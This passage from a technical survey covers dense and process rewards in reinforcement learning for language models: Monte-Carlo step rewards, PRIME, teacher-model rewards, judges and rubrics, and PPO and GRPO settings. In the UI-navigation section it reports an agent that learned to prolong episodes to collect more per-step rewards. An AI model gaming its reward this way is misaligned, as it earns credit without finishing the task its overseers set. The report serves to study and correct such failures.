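Like RED's token rewards, the step rewards add up to the outcome reward minus a value for the prompt. If all responses to a prompt share one estimate of that value, the step rewards make no difference to response-level GRPO. In PPO, their benefit depends on how much more accurate the sampled estimates are than the critic's predictions.

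Obtaining this signal by sampling requires generating much more text. Singh and colleagues cut each response at five fixed positions and sampled four continuations from each, for a total of 20. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation is on average about half as long as the response, so the 20 continuations add about as much text as ten more responses. In their runs, continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens.

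Another option is to use continuations only to label training data for a PRM. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels usually come from this method or from human annotation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) automated the labelling because expert annotation was difficult to scale. But in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), Yuan, Li and colleagues calculate that a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 extra generations. In their experiments, collecting the data and training the PRM took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

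The labels can be hard or soft. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so in the example the label would be 1 both before and after the mistake. With eight continuations, even a mistake from which the model recovers only 10% of the time would get a label of 1 in 57% of cases. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. It is an unbiased estimate of the model's own success rate, which is the right quantity for the policy gradient. Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels underestimate good steps on problems that are too hard for the model to finish, which is true if the aim is to measure a step's value to a better solver.

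With a learned preference reward, $R$ can be the reward model's score for each completed continuation, so the reward model never has to score incomplete text. For agents, the main obstacle is returning to the same point to try another continuation. Zhang points out that giving the model the same text again does not restore an external environment, and an agent cannot unsend an email.

### Progress measured by a second policy

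A partial response may be hopeless for one model and promising for another. Setlur and colleagues' progress reward, which Singh and colleagues list among the main kinds of process reward, uses a second policy, the prover. The reward for a step is the change in the prover's chance of success:

$$r_{\text{step}}=V^{\mu}(s_{\text{after}})-V^{\mu}(s_{\text{before}})$$

where $\mu$ is the prover. Sampled continuations can estimate both values.

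Suppose the model being trained fails in all four continuations from before a step and all four from after it, while the prover succeeds in one of four before and three of four after. The step's reward is zero when calculated from the model's continuations and +0.5 when calculated from the prover's. A prover can therefore provide information about problems that the model never solves.

A prover that always fails, or that can recover from any mistake, gives every step a reward of zero. A strong prover may also reward a step that the model cannot yet build on, such as reducing a problem to an integral that only the prover can solve. The number of continuations is the same as for the Monte-Carlo reward, but a larger prover needs more compute for each one.

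### Token rewards from probability ratios

Some methods avoid both step labels and extra continuations. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several, including one that derives approximate step labels from the correctness of the final answer. The method that Cui and colleagues introduced, PRIME, trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ as a reward model and gives each token the reward

$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

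The formula is the same as for token rewards from a DPO model, but PRIME learns from right and wrong answers and updates the reward model throughout the run:

1. Sample four responses to each prompt and check them.
2. Keep the prompts whose success rate is in a middle range.
3. Update $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of a response's token rewards, passed through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, predicts whether it is correct.
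4. For each token, add the implicit rewards from that point on, minus a baseline, to the response's ordinary advantage.

Yuan and colleagues had already shown why the partial sums can serve as estimates of value. Let $r_\phi(y)$ be the sum over a full response, so that $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}=\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's possible continuations leaves the ratio for the text so far, because the probabilities of all continuations under $\pi_\phi$ add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

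$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_\phi(y_i)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big]$$

The partial sum is thus a kind of average of the final scores that could still follow. It approaches the ordinary average when $\beta$ is very large and the maximum when $\beta$ is very small. Cui and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$. At that value, if good continuations clearly outscore bad ones, reducing the share of good continuations from three in four to one in four lowers the sum by only $0.05\times\ln 3$, or about 0.055. The estimate is therefore optimistic, much like a hard label.

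The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not. It shows that the partial sums are consistent with the model's own final score, but not that the score is right.

PRIME nevertheless worked well on mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. After 240 updates, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0 on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for RLOO with outcome rewards alone. Each update took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), but PRIME needed 40% as many updates to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the training time.

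One of the paper's ablations suggests that timing was not the only source of the gain. Let $v_\phi(y_{<t})$ be the sum of the token rewards before token $t$. Used as a baseline in place of a critic, it gives an advantage of $R(y)-v_\phi(y_{<t})$. Used as a reward, the same model gives

$$R(y)+\sum_{s\ge t}r_\phi(y_s)=R(y)+v_\phi(y)-v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

The second version did much better. The two differ only by $v_\phi(y)$, which is the same for every token in the response, so the improvement in this comparison came from adding a graded score for the whole response. When that score is negative, it also gives wrong responses a negative advantage, whereas an outcome reward of zero without a baseline gives them an advantage of zero.

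The reward model had to be kept up to date. When Cui and colleagues trained one in advance on 500,000 examples and then froze it, its accuracy fell as the policy changed. Reward models that they kept updating became more accurate.

A probability ratio is useful as a reward only if it has been trained to predict success. As a control, Singh and colleagues used the probability ratio between the model in training and its reference as the reward. This is the KL penalty with its sign reversed, so it rewards whatever changes the model has already made. They took the part of the resulting update that reweighting whole responses could not produce and compared it with their estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. The cosine similarity was −0.01, compared with 0.84 for the Monte-Carlo reward, where 1 would mean the same direction. Because the control's ratio was not trained to predict success,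 this result does not test PRIME itself.

In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Li and colleagues (2026) scored an agent's steps using the probability ratio between a model trained with reinforcement learning and its reference model. These scores helped them choose among several attempts and find the step that caused a failure, but they did not use the scores as a training reward.

### Token targets from a teacher model

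A stronger model can also score every token that the model in training writes. One common form of reward is

$$r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. This is the KL penalty with $\beta=1$ and the teacher in place of the reference model. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token earns −2.30. If the teacher gives it 0.9, it earns +0.59. The teacher only has to process the finished response once, without generating anything, but the two models must split text into tokens in the same way. The signal is available even when every response in a group fails.

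The reward is risky because it measures agreement with the teacher rather than success. Its average at each token is the negative KL divergence between the model's predictions and the teacher's, so it is highest when the model copies the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. Because this average is never positive, adding the rewards over a response also tends to penalise longer responses. Crediting each token only with its own reward avoids this. The teacher's probabilities may also be a poor guide after an opening that the teacher would rarely write.

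### Language-model judges and rubrics

A language model can judge each turn of a conversation or an agent's task. Scoring a 20-turn conversation this way takes 20 calls. Each call includes all the earlier turns, so the judge processes 210 turns of text in total unless the software reuses earlier computation. A single call with the whole transcript takes less computation, but the score for turn 3 may depend on turn 15, which can bias PPO in the same way as attention-based redistribution.

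A judge may also reward a turn that sounds competent but does not help. Zhang treats judges, PRMs and probability ratios as proxies for credit unless someone has calibrated them against continuations or interventions. A practitioner can do this calibration on a few dozen saved turns, as with phrases.

Judges can also grade a finished response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Bansal, Amer and colleagues used a rubric and GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned these explanations into four criteria, such as preserving the user's intent, and a judge scored each rewrite from 0 to 2 on each criterion. The reward combined this rubric score with a graded measure of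 how many of the top search results contained the answer and how highly those results ranked.

Under a binary reward for finding the answer in the top ten results, 18% of groups received no reward, and only 6.5% contained any difference in reward. If both figures describe the same groups, every attempt succeeded in about 75% of them, so most ties came from a check that was too easy. A stricter binary check might have removed some of these ties without extra resources.

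| Reward | Groups with different rewards | Answer in top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded results and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The graded search reward broke many of the ties but did no better than the original queries. Adding the rubric broke ties in only a few more groups, but it raised the success rate by two points. Two judges not used in training also rated the resulting answers slightly higher. So what the reward measured mattered, as well as how often it varied. Even with the full reward, more than half of the groups remained tied.

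Although the paper is about tasks without automatic checks, its experiment used questions with known answers, and the search part of the reward depends on those answers. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about preference rewards. The rubric requires one judge call per response, and any quality the experts left out of the criteria goes unrewarded.

### Partial credit for finished responses

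When answers can be checked automatically, a rule can often grade partial success with very little computation. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from long documents and used GRPO to train models to put them back in order. A perfect order scored 1. Any other order that used every paragraph once scored the fraction of paragraphs in the right place, and an invalid answer scored 0.

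A random order of eight paragraphs is completely right once in 40,320 attempts, but it puts one paragraph in the right place on average, for a partial-credit score of 0.125. With two paragraphs, partial credit makes no difference because the order is either completely right or completely wrong.

When training rewarded only perfect orders instead of giving partial credit, Llama-3.1-8B did about as well on a benchmark of long-text tasks, but Qwen2.5-7B did much worse. Xiao and colleagues suggest that rare rewards made training unstable. Measuring the share of tied groups for each model would test this directly.

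Partial credit can greatly improve training when full success is rare. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem. The model solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with a right-or-wrong reward, and 92.2% after training in which a judge also rewarded five intermediate results. The conditions were ideal because the team knew the solution and could choose intermediate results to fit it.

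Clay and colleagues also started from a version of the model they had trained to avoid the correct answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6 with the milestones, but it never solved the problem. A rising partial score therefore doesn't prove that the model is getting closer to full success.

In another of their tests, the model had to reproduce a film quotation exactly. Giving partial credit for similar text raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 10% with the exact-match reward to nearly 50%. But a model that had already learned the quotation did better with the exact-match reward, probably because partial credit gave nearly correct text almost as much reward as the exact quotation.

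*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared process and outcome rewards for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model got 63.7% of final answers correct with the process reward and 53.8% with the outcome reward. However, the process reward was a single score per response, based on the share of steps that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for very long solutions. It was therefore finer-grained than the outcome reward but no more frequent, so the result does not show whether rewarding each step separately helps.

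Mixing in the outcome reward lowered accuracy. With 90% of the weight on the process reward, the model scored 61.1%. With 10%, it scored 49.3%, which is lower than its score with the outcome reward alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The abstract also states that process rewards led to more valid reasoning, but the paper's results show the opposite. On 45 problems, 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model. The process-trained model also had a lower share of correct steps (64% compared with 77%), although its reward was meant to increase that share. The process reward did improve the final answers in this experiment.

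### Costs and risks compared

Some of these signals need only a simple text comparison, and others take many times the computation needed to generate the response. Human labels require work mainly before training, while most of the other signals add computation for every response.

| Signal | Granularity | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error labels (Wu and colleagues) | Sub-sentence, sentence or response | Six minutes per labelled response, then reward-model passes | Rewards for each clean segment favour longer text |
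| PRM with human labels | Step | About eleven labels per training solution, then one PRM pass | Correct but useless steps score well |
| Monte-Carlo reward | Any chosen segment | 20 continuations with five cuts and $k=4$ | Noisy estimates; some environments cannot be restored |
| Progress reward | Any chosen segment | As for Monte-Carlo, at the prover's cost per token | Prover too weak, too strong or unlike the model |
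| PRIME | Token | 28% more time per update | Reward model becomes outdated or fits outcomes poorly |
| Teacher model | Token | One teacher pass | Copies the teacher's mistakes |
| Judge for each turn | Turn | One call per turn | Rewards turns that only sound useful |
| Graded rubric | Response | One judge call, after about 100 expert grades | Ignores whatever the criteria leave out |
| Partial credit by rule | Response | Almost none | Near misses may earn too much |

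## Using dense rewards in PPO

PPO accepts a reward at any token, so a dense reward needs no change to the algorithm. Whether it helps depends largely on the critic and on $\lambda$, which controls how quickly GAE reduces the weight of later temporal-difference errors.

### One reward, followed by hand

Take a response of 200 tokens with a final reward of 1, no KL penalty and no discounting. Early in training the critic may still predict zero everywhere, so the surprise at each token is simply the reward paid there. If the whole reward arrives at the last token and $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage of token $t$ is

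$$A_t=0.95^{\,200-t}$$

The last token gets 1 and the first gets $0.95^{199}$, or about 0.00004. If each token instead receives an equal share of 0.005, the advantage is

$$A_t=0.005\,\big(1+0.95+\dots+0.95^{\,200-t}\big)=0.1\,\big(1-0.95^{\,201-t}\big)$$

With equal shares, the first token's advantage rises to about 0.1, and the last token's falls from 1 to 0.005. As Schulman and colleagues explain, GAE gives almost no weight to surprises much more than $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps ahead, which is 20 tokens here. A single reward 199 tokens away therefore adds almost nothing to the first token's advantage, while equal shares put some of the reward within 20 tokens of every token.

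With $\lambda=1$ there is no such limit, and an accurate critic removes most of the problem even at $\lambda=0.95$. For example, suppose token 100 raises this response's chance of success from one half to certainty. An accurate critic predicts the reward still to come, which depends on how the reward is distributed across tokens.

| Critic | $\lambda$ | Reward | Token 1 | Token 100 | Token 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
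| Zero | 0.95 | At the end | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 1 |
| Zero | 0.95 | Equal shares | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Zero | 1 | At the end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 1 | Equal shares | 1 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Accurate | 0.95 | At the end | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accurate | 0.95 | Equal shares | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Accurate | 1 | At the end | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accurate | 1 | Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

With an untrained critic and $\lambda=1$, sharing the reward across tokens doesn't increase the first token's credit and reduces the credit of later ones. With an accurate critic, sharing is harmful. Token 100 gets only half the credit it should because earlier tokens have already received nearly half of the reward. At $\lambda=0.95$, token 1 gets 0.05 in a success and −0.05 in a failure, which is noise because token 1 made no difference to the outcome.

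Exact shaping is safer because its potential works like a better initial value estimate for the critic. With a good potential, the "zero" rows of the table become the "accurate" ones at the first update. The potential adds little once the critic has learned the same information.

Redistributing an existing reward across tokens mostly helps PPO while the critic is poor, and it helps more when responses are long. This fits Chan and colleagues' result on film reviews, where splitting the reward equally across tokens kept training stable at lengths that destabilised training with a sparse reward. It also suggests that improving the critic would be a simpler remedy.

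### Repairing the critic instead

RLHF software commonly starts the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both produce one number from a text. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this can ruin training on long mathematical reasoning. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. When it is used as a critic, its predictions rise as the response gets longer, so nearly every token has a positive temporal-difference error. GAE adds up these errors from each token onward, which gives early tokens the largest advantages, and the model learns to write shorter and shorter responses.

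The paper's method, VC-PPO, pretrains the critic on responses from a fixed policy before the policy starts to learn, and uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. A critic normally learns from targets equal to its old prediction plus the GAE advantage. In the example above, the target at token 1 is 0.00004 with the sparse reward, although the reward still to come is 1. Splitting the reward into equal shares raises the target to 0.1, which is still ten times too low. Setting $\lambda=1$ for the critic makes the target exactly 1, and the policy can still use a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise.

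With a context of 8,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 5.6% of AIME problems after ordinary PPO, 35.8% after GRPO and 41.9% after VC-PPO. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6% to 49.0%, but this compares a short-context baseline with a long-context result. After 100 policy updates, accuracy rose from 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining to 30.1% with 100, then fell to 25.1% with 150.

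*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added five more changes and raised the same kind of baseline from 5 to 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO. Three runs all peaked at 60 or 61. Removing critic pretraining lowered the score to 11, and removing the separate values of $\lambda$ lowered it to 33. The losses from removing each of the seven changes separately add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain, so the changes evidently depend on one another. The 49 points lost without pretraining therefore can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

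More recently, *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) pretrained the critic on responses from models of different strengths. A critic pretrained only on the starting model's responses would get few examples of long reasoning that succeeds, because only 5.0% of that model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% late in training. The 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5 on seven benchmarks, against 76.4 for a modern version of GRPO, although about 1.5 points of the gain came from also using the critic to choose prompts. Without critic-based prompt selection, a 397-billion-parameter model reached 87.3, against 85.1 for GRPO. Each update took 27–40% longer than with GRPO, but most of that extra time is already part of running PPO.

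The simplest fix is to delay using the critic's predictions. *EVPO* (2026) tested two ways of doing this in two small puzzle games. One trained the critic alone for 200 steps before the policy began to learn, and the other replaced the critic's predictions with the batch average for the first 25 or 50 steps. Both did better than ordinary PPO in comparisons that used the same random seed.

All of these experiments kept the original reward at the end of the response, so none shows whether a dense reward would have worked as well or helped further. They also mostly used checkable answers and very long responses. The faulty starting point is common in RLHF, so the diagnosis should also apply to preference rewards, but a chat model that writes 300 tokens has much less to gain than one that writes 20,000. I still think critic pretraining and a critic $\lambda$ of 1 are worth trying before building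 a dense reward just to deliver the same score earlier.

### What a better critic cannot add

A critic forecasts the reward it is given, and no forecast can separate two responses that the reward treats alike. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, ran into this while training agents to work in a Linux terminal. They tracked the critic's explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[G_t-V_t]}{\mathrm{Var}[G_t]}$$

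where $G_t$ is the reward that actually followed. A perfect critic scores 1 and a constant prediction scores 0. Below zero, subtracting the critic's prediction adds noise. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, a faster critic learning rate raised explained variance from −39 to +0.11, yet the reward the agent earned stayed flat. Many tasks were too hard for it to finish, so partly successful attempts scored zero along with hopeless ones.

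The team then rewarded each attempt by the number of automatic tests it passed. With this reward, the 122-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The team did not report a matching run with a pass-or-fail reward. An earlier pass-or-fail run gained only 3.4 points, but it also used different tasks, a weaker starting model and an untrained critic, so we don't know how much the change in reward contributed.

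Explained variance is thus worth checking first. If it is low or negative, the critic needs improvement. If it is high and the policy still does not improve, the reward may lack information, and a new source of scores is more promising than another way to distribute the existing ones.

### Where to pay the reward

A score for a sentence, step or turn belongs at the last token of that segment. Giving it earlier makes the reward depend on text the model has not yet written, which can bias PPO. A score for the whole response belongs at the end, unless the critic is too inaccurate to use it there. Yang and colleagues used test counts to make the reward finer in value, but still gave it at the last token and relied on the critic to assign credit to earlier tokens.

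Giving the whole reward at the final token also makes the critic's target easier to predict. With $\lambda=1$, the target at every token is the response's final score. If the reward is instead split equally across tokens, the target shrinks as the response goes on, so the critic has to predict how much text is left as well as the final score.

Dividing the reward equally among tokens can also bias response length. Suppose two responses both score 1, one with 200 tokens and one with 400, and the critic always predicts zero. At $\lambda=1$, the credit for token 101 is 0.5 in the shorter response and 0.75 in the longer one, because more of the longer response's reward is still to come. At $\lambda=0.95$, it is about 0.10 in the shorter response and 0.05 in the longer one, because each token's share is smaller in the longer response. Whether longer or shorter responses are favored therefore depends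 on $\lambda$ and is unrelated to quality.

The critic must predict the return before the action being evaluated. For an agent that acts in steps, this means reading the critic's output at the last token before the action begins. If the prediction already took the action into account, it would cancel part of the credit for that action.

### Scale against the KL penalty

The KL penalty is already a dense reward, so it can outweigh a sparse score at early tokens. Suppose the divergence averages 0.02 per token and $\beta=0.05$. The penalty subtracts 0.001 per token, or 0.2 over the 200 tokens, which is a fifth of the final reward of 1. But with an untrained critic and $\lambda=0.95$, the first token's advantage includes about −0.02 from penalties and only +0.00004 from the reward. The training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the penalty. Dividing the reward equally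 among the tokens or setting $\lambda=1$ restores the intended five-to-one ratio of reward to penalty.

Redistributing the reward leaves its total unchanged, so $\beta$ can stay the same. Adding a reward that widens the gaps between responses makes the KL penalty relatively weaker, so a gain may come from looser regularisation instead of better credit assignment. Logging the size of each term per response and comparing runs that end with a similar KL divergence helps avoid mistaking one for the other.

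There is little published evidence on this setting for preference rewards. VC-PPO set the KL penalty to zero because a rule-based check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and Yang and colleagues also removed it. With a preference model, the penalty usually stays, so the critic has to predict future penalties as well as the score.

### Discounting and longer episodes

A discount factor below 1 and a $\lambda$ below 1 both reduce the weight of distant rewards, but Schulman and colleagues point out that discounting biases the gradient even when the critic is perfect, whereas a $\lambda$ below 1 does so only when the critic is wrong. When the reward is a single score at the end of the response, this favours leaving the discount at 1 and adjusting $\lambda$.

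*Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2026) used step rewards that accumulate over a task to train an 8-billion-parameter model to operate iPhone apps. One language model judged every step and another judged the finished task. The team chose PPO because its critic can use the timing of step rewards, while GRPO in its usual form adds them into a single total before using them.

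An early run gave a reward of +1 for each approved step and +10 for completing the task, without discounting or penalties. An agent that finished in six approved steps scored 16, while one that took all 30 steps, got 25 approvals and never finished scored 25. The agent therefore learned to prolong its episodes. This run used GRPO, so the problem came from the reward rather than from PPO.

The revised reward discounts future step rewards by half at each step but leaves the final reward undiscounted:

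$$G_t=R_T+\sum_{k=t}^{T}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k-t}r_k$$

Approved steps can now contribute at most 2 in total, the same as completing the task. This limits the incentive to delay but does not remove it. An agent that finishes with one approved step earns $2+1=3$, while one that takes an extra approved step first earns $2+1+0.5=3.5$, and more such steps bring the total close to 4. The penalties added at the same time, including −2 for acting after the task is done and −0.75 for running out of steps, presumably make stalling unprofitable. The study did not test the discount separately.

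After 336 updates, PPO with dense and final rewards completed 32.4% of tasks on UINavBench, a test with real iPhone apps, compared with 21.6% for PPO with the final reward alone. On Android apps, which the agent had not used in reinforcement learning, PPO with both rewards completed 32.8%, compared with 19.8%. It did worse on iOSWorld, a set of synthetic apps, where it completed 2.3% of tasks (about three), compared with 7.5% (about ten) for the final reward alone. The dense reward also required a judge call at every step, and comparing the methods by number of updates does not account for those calls.

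Discounting step rewards separately is appropriate when they are meant to add to the final reward. It would break potential-based shaping, whose terms cancel only when they use the same discount as the return. If the step rewards redistribute a final score across the steps, separate discounting would shrink most of that score to almost nothing.

### Choosing λ, and turns instead of tokens

The right $\lambda$ depends on how reliable the critic is. With a pretrained critic, VC-PPO's accuracy was 34.3% at $\lambda=0.9$, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The policy did best when its updates relied on the critic only a little. With an untrained critic, $\lambda=1$ is the safer choice, as the worked example shows.

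VAPO adjusts $\lambda$ to the length $T$ of each response:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha T}$$

GAE then covers a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response, whatever its length. The share of the final reward that reaches the first token directly is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is very sensitive to $\alpha$. With VAPO's $\alpha=0.05$, this share is two billionths, so early tokens depend completely on the critic. With Shen and colleagues' $\alpha=1.5$, it is about one half. For a 200-token response, VAPO's setting gives $\lambda=0.9$, lower than the usual default. Using this setting without also pretraining the critic could make training worse.

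*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also shortens the distance between an action and the final reward, in conversations and agent tasks, by treating each turn as a single action. The critic makes one prediction before the model's reply, GAE runs over turns, and every token in the reply gets the same advantage. With the team's preferred settings, a discount of 0.99 and $\lambda=0.9$, about 35% of the final reward reaches the first turn of a ten-turn episode. If the same settings were applied to single tokens, almost nothing would remain after a few dozen tokens. In the team's experiments, token-level PPO needed both values fixed at 1.

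On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter model earned an average reward of 3.74 with Turn-PPO and 2.90 with token-level PPO, and a 3-billion-parameter model earned 2.29 and 1.93. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Turn-PPO's gains were only 0.01 to 0.03. GRPO crashed in three of the five settings. Turn-PPO adds no dense reward and takes no more computation than token-level PPO, so it is a natural baseline for any per-turn reward, but it cannot distinguish a good sentence from a bad one within the same turn.

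### Normalising rewards and advantages

Dividing rewards by a constant is harmless if the constant stays the same throughout training. Yang and colleagues always divided the number of passed tests by 20. Dividing by the highest count in each batch would have given the critic different targets for identical attempts in different updates. They also avoided dividing by the number of tests in each task, because passing 10 of 20 on a hard task would then earn the same reward as passing 2 of 4 on an easy one. Their choice assumes that each test represents roughly the same amount of work.

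Many PPO implementations also normalise advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, which can magnify a bad estimate. In the earlier 200-token example with an untrained critic, $\lambda=0.95$ and a sparse reward, if half of the responses score 1 and half score 0, the average advantage is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.15. After normalisation, the first token gets about −0.33 in successes and failures alike, while the last token of a success gets +6.2. The first token's advantage carries no information about whether the response succeeded, because normalisation cannot restore a signal that GAE failed to pass back to it.

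Software failures can also distort the statistics. Duan and colleagues excluded episodes that ended because an app failed to load or a connection dropped. Counting them as zeros would have lowered the standard deviation and enlarged every advantage from the valid episodes.

Normalising the dense reward separately should be tested on its own. It was essential for Yin and colleagues' segment scores, but it also changes the dense reward's weight relative to the final score and the KL penalty.

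### Critic learning rate

The critic usually needs a higher learning rate than the policy because its target moves whenever the policy changes. The ratio of the critic's learning rate to the policy's was 2 in VC-PPO and VAPO, 5 in S3AC, 10 in Turn-PPO and 100 in the iPhone study, where the critic trained only a small set of added weights. *T1* reports both 15 and 30. These ratios vary too much to suggest a default, but Li and colleagues found that even slight changes could make training fail, so it is worth running a small search over ratios whenever the reward changes. Otherwise, a dense reward may appear better only because its critic had a better learning rate.

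A newly added output layer can also dominate the critic's gradient early in training. In S3AC's 35-billion-parameter model, this layer had only 2,048 weights but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient in the first ten updates. As a result, gradient clipping at the usual limit shrank nearly every update to the rest of the critic. Starting the layer with smaller weights cut the early prediction error from 0.72 to 0.45. Raising the clipping limit tenfold reduced the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5% but left the final error about the same.

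PPO should also compute the advantages for each batch before updating the critic on that batch. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case in which the critic is updated first and fits the batch perfectly, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from any reward, dense or sparse.

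## Using dense rewards in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a practitioner has to decide where in the advantage calculation to use a process score. In their survey of policy optimisation, Shen and colleagues distinguish changes to the reward from changes to the advantage computed from it. In GRPO the two can have very different effects, because only a change to the reward goes through the division by the group's standard deviation.

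### Adding before or after normalisation

Let $R_i$ be the outcome reward of response $i$, $S_i$ a process score for the same response (for example, the average score of its steps) and $w$ the weight on that score. The simplest option adds the two and normalises the sum:

$$A_i=\frac{(R_i+wS_i)-\mathrm{mean}(R+wS)}{\mathrm{std}(R+wS)}$$

The alternative is to normalise each signal on its own and then add them, with zero in place of any term whose standard deviation is zero:

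$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}+w\,\frac{S_i-\mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

The table shows the advantages of four responses with process scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, weighted by 0.1. It covers three cases, in which one answer is correct, all four are wrong, or the outcome is a preference score that barely separates them. The last column shows the advantages when the outcome and process rewards are added and the group mean is subtracted, without dividing by the standard deviation.

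| Outcome rewards | Add, then normalise | Normalise separately, then add | Add, no division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.59, −0.59, −0.55 | +1.59, −0.58, −0.58, −0.44 | +0.73, −0.25, −0.25, −0.23 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.14, 0, 0, +0.14 | −0.02, 0, 0, +0.02 |
| 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | +1.68, −0.76, −0.76, −0.15 | +1.59, −0.58, −0.58, −0.44 | +0.055, −0.025, −0.025, −0.005 |

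Without process scores, the first row would have one advantage of +1.73 and three of −0.58, so adding the scores before normalizing changes the advantages by at most 0.03. In the tied group, the same scores alone determine the advantages, as the prediction reward did in Wang's ALFWorld runs. A weight of 0.001 would still give −1.41 and +1.41, because $w$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The advantages would shrink only if $w$ were small enough for the constant that software adds to the denominator to matter. Every tied group therefore trains the model on process scores alone, with advantages about as large as an outcome reward would produce.

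The problem is milder for the preference scores in the third row. The process score moves the fourth response from −0.58 to −0.15, because the gap of 0.1 between preference scores is not much larger than the weighted gaps between process scores. When the signals are added first, the influence of the process score therefore varies from group to group with the spread of the outcome rewards.

With separate normalisation, the weight again controls how much the process score contributes. The contributions are −0.14, 0, 0 and +0.14 in every row, and halving the weight would halve them. But the division now enlarges small differences between process scores, as it does with preference scores, so process scores of 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.42 would make the same contributions. Dividing the process scores by a constant fixed for the whole run would avoid this.

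### Leaving out the standard deviation

In Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, the order of the two operations makes no difference:

$$(R_i+wS_i)-\mathrm{mean}(R+wS)=\big(R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)\big)+w\big(S_i-\mathrm{mean}(S)\big)$$

The weight now works as intended in both tied and mixed groups, but tied groups contribute very little. The advantages in the second row are 0.02, compared with 0.73 for the correct answer in the first. A larger weight would increase the advantages in tied groups, but it would also give the process score more influence where the outcome reward already separates the responses. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's loss by its length. That division makes the penalty on each token of a wrong answer smaller as the answer gets longer.

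In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested removing the division by the standard deviation. They trained three Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and evaluated them on eight benchmarks. Removing the division raised ordinary GRPO's average accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. With a process reward added, the gain was 0.6 to 2.4 points. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the process reward did worse than plain GRPO with the division (35.9 against 36.6) but better without it (38.0). Liu and colleagues explain that their advantages vary within a response, and that the standard deviation between responses can become extremely small, so dividing by it inflates the advantages. If adding a process reward to GRPO brings no benefit, removing the division is worth trying before giving up on the reward.

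### Credit for separate steps

The formulas so far give every token in a response the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also described a version of GRPO for step scores. It normalises all the step scores in the group together and credits each step with the sum of the normalised scores from that step on:

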